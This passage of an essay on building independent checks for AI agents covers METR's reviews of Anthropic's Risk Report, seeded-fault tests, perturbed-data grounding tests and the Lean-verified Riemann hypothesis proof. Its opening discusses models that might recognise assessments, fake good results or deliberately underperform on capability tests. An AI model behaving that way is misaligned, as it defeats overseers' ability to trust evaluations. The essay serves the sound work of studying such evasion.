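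That step has the form of Wimsatt's parallel routes and depends on the same assumption. Suppose, using invented numbers, that hidden misalignment has a prior probability of 20% and each line of evidence divides the odds by 3. Four independent lines reduce the probability to 0.3%. If all four would look equally reassuring because the models recognise when they are being assessed, they count as one line and the probability is 7.7%. The real figure might be anywhere in between, because the lines differ in how much they depend on behaviour in tests.

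In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They judged the Risk Report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

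This fits the argument about how hard faking is, and also shows its limits. Evidence of good behaviour was not strong enough to support the conclusion alone, but it was more persuasive alongside evidence that the models would have struggled to fake good results on so many checks, or to cause a catastrophe, if they had tried. Capability tests are also checks, however, and a model could deliberately underperform on them. Anthropic therefore argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and acknowledges that it might be wrong about this too. Hiding an ability throughout training would usually mean giving up reward, which makes it less likely but still possible.

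METR's agreement with Anthropic is also not an independent measurement. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the company's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. If the report omitted something important, they would probably have missed it too. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and its feedback did not change the conclusions. The reviewers' main contribution was to check whether the report's evidence supported its claims, which did not require new evidence.

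The limit on capabilities may not last long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. This finding suggests that the models were gaining general research ability quickly, and a capable researcher is likely to be good at working out how a test works. However, the threshold does not measure how well a model can deceive its checks.

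## Choosing and maintaining a set of checks

A project can't measure every error its checks share, but it can list the causes it knows about before it chooses them. For the coding agent, the maintainers would write down what could make each check pass a bad patch, then look for causes that affect more than one check:

| Why a bad patch might pass | Hidden tests | AI judge | Maintainer's review | Reports from users |
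|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone misreads an ambiguous bug report in the same way | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The fault appears only with a rare input | Yes | Yes | Yes | For a while |
| Tidy comments make the patch look careful | No | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| The code works, but the next person won't understand it | Yes | Perhaps | No | Yes |

An ambiguous bug report or a rare input could get a bad patch past every check that the maintainers run before merging. A second AI judge would have the same weaknesses as the first, so it would help little with either problem. For an ambiguous report, the maintainers could instead ask the person who reported the bug to try the patch, since that person knows what the report meant. For rare inputs, a program could run the old and new code on thousands of random inputs and list every difference. The maintainers could also ask for a formal proof about a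 small, critical function, which would cover every input but only for the property that somebody wrote down.

Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, give similar advice to economists who use AI to turn text and images into data. They too warn that agreement among AI models is weaker evidence than it appears. They also cite a replication of annotation tasks from 21 published studies, in which a few rewordings of the prompt could make almost any hypothesis look statistically significant. The maintainers should therefore settle an AI judge's instructions before seeing its verdicts.

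### Giving each check one job

The maintainers can use a check to train the agent, use it to choose between finished versions, or hold it in reserve from both. For example, they might train on the visible tests and one AI judge, choose between versions with the hidden tests, and reserve expert reviews of a random sample. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) provides a 27-question form for documenting an evaluation, including whether its purpose is to guide development, choose between models or decide whether a system is ready for use.

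The maintainers also need a log of what happens afterwards. Each entry should give the date, the agent's version, who saw the results and what they changed. If a developer reads the reserve reviews and then alters the training, those reviews become less useful as an independent check, and the project will need a new reserve.

Checks also change. In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) apply the vocabulary of measurement science to benchmarks and conclude that changing the procedure, even just the guidelines for human raters, creates a new instrument. By that standard, an AI judge becomes a new instrument when someone rewords its instructions or its provider updates the model. If the pass rate then falls from 70% to 62%, the agent may have got worse or the judge may have got stricter. The maintainers can find out by running both versions of the judge on the same patches.

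When checks disagree about a patch, someone should find out why before averaging the results or taking a vote. If three checks approve a patch and the fourth, the only one that ran the code on a large file, rejects it, a majority vote could lead to merging a patch that crashes. Some disagreements will arise because the checks measure different qualities, such as correctness and style, which is why discriminant validity matters. Others will show that the criterion is unclear, in which case Dell and Rambachan recommend refining it.

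The project's report on a patch should also list the remaining causes of error. "Four checks passed" overstates the evidence if all four relied on the same bug report. The project's report would be more useful if it added that nobody had asked the person who filed the bug what they meant.

### Seeded faults

The maintainers can test a check on patches whose quality they already know. They might take a patch that has worked well for years and make several copies, each with one deliberate fault. They also need to include the original, because a check that rejected everything would catch every fault.

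*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) demonstrated this design with a chemistry exercise. The sound case described a student synthesis of adipic acid with a yield of 55.5%. Lavinda wrote five variants, each with one intended flaw, and asked ChatGPT to evaluate each of the six cases in a separate conversation. In each conversation, Lavinda then said that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, and finally asked for a line-by-line check.

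ChatGPT first found three of the five flaws: an impossible yield of 121%, a wrong melting point and a misidentified infrared signal. It missed that one variant had too little hydrogen peroxide and that another used 2.75 litres of an ingredient instead of 2.75 millilitres. It found both after the remark about the teaching assistant, and the line-by-line check found nothing more.

ChatGPT did not always reach the right answer after noticing a flaw. In the case with the wrong volume, it recognised the mistake but kept its calculated yield of 51.2%, although the correct yield was 55.5%. In the sound case it kept the right yield but also raised speculative doubts, such as calling the melting point "almost too good". Someone who had tested only the flawed cases would have seen the benefit of challenging the model, but not that it can also prompt speculative doubts about sound work.

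These results are too few to show how reliable ChatGPT is. Lavinda ran each case once, on a model that the free website did not identify, and judged the answers knowing which cases were flawed. Some variants changed more than one detail. The remark about the teaching assistant may have helped because it mentioned an authority, or just because it prompted the model to recheck.

A project that wanted to estimate error rates would need many more cases. An AI judge that catches all of 30 seeded faults might still miss 10% of such faults, since a judge with that miss rate would catch all 30 about 4% of the time. The maintainers would also need a similar number of good patches to estimate how often the judge rejects sound work.

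Even a large set of seeded cases contains only the faults that somebody thought of. Suppose a judge catches 95% of the seeded faults, but 40% of the agent's bad patches come from a kind of misreading that nobody seeded and the judge never catches. If it catches 95% of the rest, it catches only 57% of the agent's bad patches overall. The maintainers can reduce this problem by adding patches that passed every check and later caused trouble, but the set will still leave out faults that nobody has noticed yet.

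### Paired versions of the same data

An agent can also give the right answer without using the evidence in front of it, and most checks would approve the answer anyway. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested for this with 18 biology questions about data on gene activity in single cells. They made several versions of the data for each question:

1. The original data.
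2. A version with the cells and genes shuffled and some labels renamed, which should not change the answer.
3. A version without the evidence for the answer, for example with the relevant gene deleted.
4. A version in which the evidence supported a different answer.

For every version, they used a statistic chosen in advance to confirm that the edit had worked. They then ran the same agents on all the versions.

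With the original data, agents built on three Claude models were 95% accurate. Without any data they were 83% accurate, so they could answer most questions from prior knowledge or by guessing well. When the evidence pointed to a different answer, they followed it in only 61% of runs. In one run with a gene deleted, the agent noticed that the gene was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left", and the benchmark marked this as correct.

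Zhang and Li therefore counted an answer as grounded in the evidence only if the agent answered correctly on the original data, changed its answer or reported a problem when the evidence disappeared, and switched its answer when the evidence was reversed. By this measure, the Claude agents' accuracy fell from 95% to 41%. Haiku 4.5, the least accurate of them on the original data, scored highest on this measure, partly because it often changed its answer when evidence disappeared without reporting that anything was missing.

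On ten of the questions, Zhang and Li also replaced the gene names with meaningless codes, so that the agents could not rely on what they knew about particular genes:

| | Real gene names | Coded names |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without any data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed the reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Grounded in the evidence | 39% | 69% |

The agents could evidently analyse the data, but their prior knowledge often seems to have overridden it. This is sometimes reasonable, because a scientist should be suspicious of data that contradict well-known biology. But in most of the runs where the agents kept the original answer, they never mentioned a conflict.

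Zhang and Li also used these runs to test the evaluators, comparing runs that followed the reversed evidence with runs that ignored it. A good evaluator would nearly always score the first kind higher, but the benchmark did so only 11% of the time, counting ties as half. Two AI judges did about as badly, at 12% and 10%. The benchmark was bound to do badly because it still used the original answer key. The judges had the same key, but they could also read a summary of each agent's analysis. When Zhang and Li told them to grade whether the answer followed from the data, the figure rose above 70%, though the judges still gave some credit to answers whose evidence was missing.

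Zhang and Li started with 193 questions and kept only the 22 that a simple statistic could settle, so the sample was not random. They then dropped four because the original data did not support the benchmark's own answer. The method is therefore also useful for finding errors in an answer key.

The maintainers could build similar pairs from bug reports. One version might say that a function should round halves up, and the other that it should round them down. An agent that submits the same patch for both is not following the report, and neither is an AI judge that approves the same patch under both. The maintainers should use bugs that are not already public, or the agent may remember the original fix.

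### The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Some tasks allow much stronger checks than a patch does. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long, far more than anyone could read in a day, but it was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct. Human experts check Mathlib, which is Lean's main library of mathematics.

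The checks covered quite different ways in which the result could have been wrong:

| Possible fault | Check |
|---|---|
| One proof checker has a bug | Several checkers, by different authors and in different programming languages, accepted the proof |
| Lean's logic has a flaw | Two of the checkers come with a proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false result |
| The proof relies on an unproved assumption | A listing of its axioms contained only Lean's three standard ones |
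| Code in the proof interferes with the checking | The checkers ran on an exported copy that could not run any code |
| The proof establishes some other theorem | Two programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis |
| Mathlib's statement is not the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory examined it |

The use of several checkers had recently been in doubt. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar had published a false, AI-assisted disproof of another famous conjecture, and it passed both Lean's kernel (the program that checks Lean proofs) and an independent checker called nanoda. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) objected that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a kernel had missed.

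de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explained that the false proof had needed two unrelated bugs, and that the nanoda version was a week out of date. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design. A further search with an AI system found more mistakes in the kernel, all of which nanoda caught. This partly answers Paulson, although the searchers were looking for bugs, and nobody had submitted a false proof that relied on them.

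Lean's developers then added checkers that should fail in different ways. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent, which rules out programming mistakes in the checker itself. The software that turns its code into a running program could still introduce bugs, so the developers translated con-leche into Rust, since the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both languages' software (De Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Even these checkers are not a final ground truth, because the consistency proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and the official kernel checked that proof.

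Claude also helped to write con-leche, so the proof and one of its checkers had a common origin. But nanoda and the official kernel, which did not come from Claude, also accepted the proof, so this overlap is not a good reason to doubt the result. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) of never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had asked it to. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* nevertheless groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends its strictest checks for them.

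Not all the checkers accepted the proof at first. Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that older versions of con-leche and its Rust translation declined to process the proof because they did not support one construction it used, not because they had found an error. A newer con-leche accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes. Another checker ran out of its permitted steps on five of the 175,187 files and accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. A count of acceptances alone would not have distinguished a checker that rejected the proof from one that could not finish checking it.

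#### Checking the statement

All these checkers would also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 mathematics papers in October, and that in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers claims to settle a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that it had passed Lean might assume it did.

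Small slips can also change a statement. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone writes it in Lean for all natural numbers, the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this version, so someone would eventually notice the mistake. A slip that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous because the proof will still pass Lean's check.

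People could examine the statement of the Riemann hypothesis directly because it is only one line long. It says that if ζ(s) = 0, where ζ is the Riemann zeta function, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. It depends on Mathlib's definition of ζ, which experts had also checked. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described the statement well before the proof existed, so nobody had adjusted it to make the proof work. The same project had proved known results about zeta and L-functions, which is some evidence that the definitions are correct.

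*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) also explains why the formal theorems mean what mathematicians intend. Confirming this still relied on human judgement, but people had to judge one line and its definitions rather than 17 million lines. The part left to human judgement isn't always so small. Xena's example is the classification of finite simple groups, whose formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that no one is known to have checked carefully.

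### Tasks without a decisive check

Suppose a manager asks an agent to write a helpful report on why a company's sales have fallen. A program can confirm that the sources exist and the figures add up, and an expert can judge the reasoning. The manager can say whether the report was useful, and next year's sales may show whether its advice worked, though they will also depend on much else. An accurate, well-argued report could still pass all the early checks but answer a question the manager didn't need answered.

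Dell and Rambachan distinguish defining a concept from applying the definition, which explains why this is harder than checking a proof. Experts had agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis says, so computers could do nearly all the remaining work. The company could write detailed criteria for a helpful report and test whether an AI judge applies them correctly, but it would still have to decide whether those criteria describe what managers find helpful, and managers may disagree.

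Paired versions of the data can help with part of the problem. If the company changes the data so that sales fell among new customers instead of existing ones, the report's explanation should change too. A report that fails this test is probably not based on the data, though one that passes may still be unhelpful in other ways. A patch can be checked more fully than a report but less fully than a proof, because the maintainers can prove that certain crashes are impossible but not that the code will be easy to understand.

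### A fifth judge or forty expert reviews

When no check is decisive, a project has to choose between adding cheap checks and adding a few expensive ones. Suppose four AI judges grade 10,000 patches and, because they share an error, rate 80% as good when the true figure is 70%. A fifth judge would cost 20 cents a patch, or $2,000. For the same money, experts could review 40 randomly chosen patches at $50 each.

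A fifth judge with the same error would leave the estimate at 80%. Even a fifth judge without the error would lower the average only to 78%. The 40 reviews on their own would have a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 40) ≈ 7.2 percentage points

The maintainers can do better by using the reviews to correct the judges' figure. If the judges' combined verdict has a correlation of 0.7 with the experts', the 40 reviews are worth at most 40/(1 − 0.7²), or about 78, reviews used alone, by the limit Dorner and colleagues proved. That reduces the standard error to about 5.2 points at best.

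In this example, the reviews are therefore better than the uncorrected estimate if the shared error is larger than about 5 points. If it were only 2 points, the correction would usually add more error than it removed. The maintainers can't tell how large the error is without some reviews, so they have a strong reason to get at least a few. After that, halving the standard error takes four times as many reviews.

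The fifth judge is more useful for deciding about individual patches, because the experts see only 40 of them. Adding it reduces the error variance of the judges' average score by 20% if their errors are independent, but by only about 5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.4.

Dell and Rambachan explain that this kind of correction works even if the AI's errors are large and systematic, as long as the items to review are chosen at random. If the maintainers sent experts only the patches on which the judges disagree, they would never discover the errors that all the judges share.

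They can review disputed patches more often if they correct for it. Suppose the judges disagree about 1,000 of the 10,000 patches, and the experts review one in 10 of these and one in 100 of the rest:

| | Patches | Reviewed | Found bad | Estimated bad in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges disagree | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 400 |
| Judges agree | 9,000 | 90 | 9 | 900 |

An estimated 1,300 patches, or 13%, are bad. Ignoring the different review rates would give 26%, because 49 of the 190 reviewed patches were bad. The table also shows why the experts should review patches that the judges agree about. In this example, patches that all the judges approved are much less likely to be bad than patches they disagreed about, but they include more than twice as many bad patches in total.

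The experts make mistakes too, so for important decisions the project should add a second anchor whose errors have different causes, such as faults that users report later. It should also draw a new random sample whenever it changes the agent or the judges, because the old correction may no longer apply.
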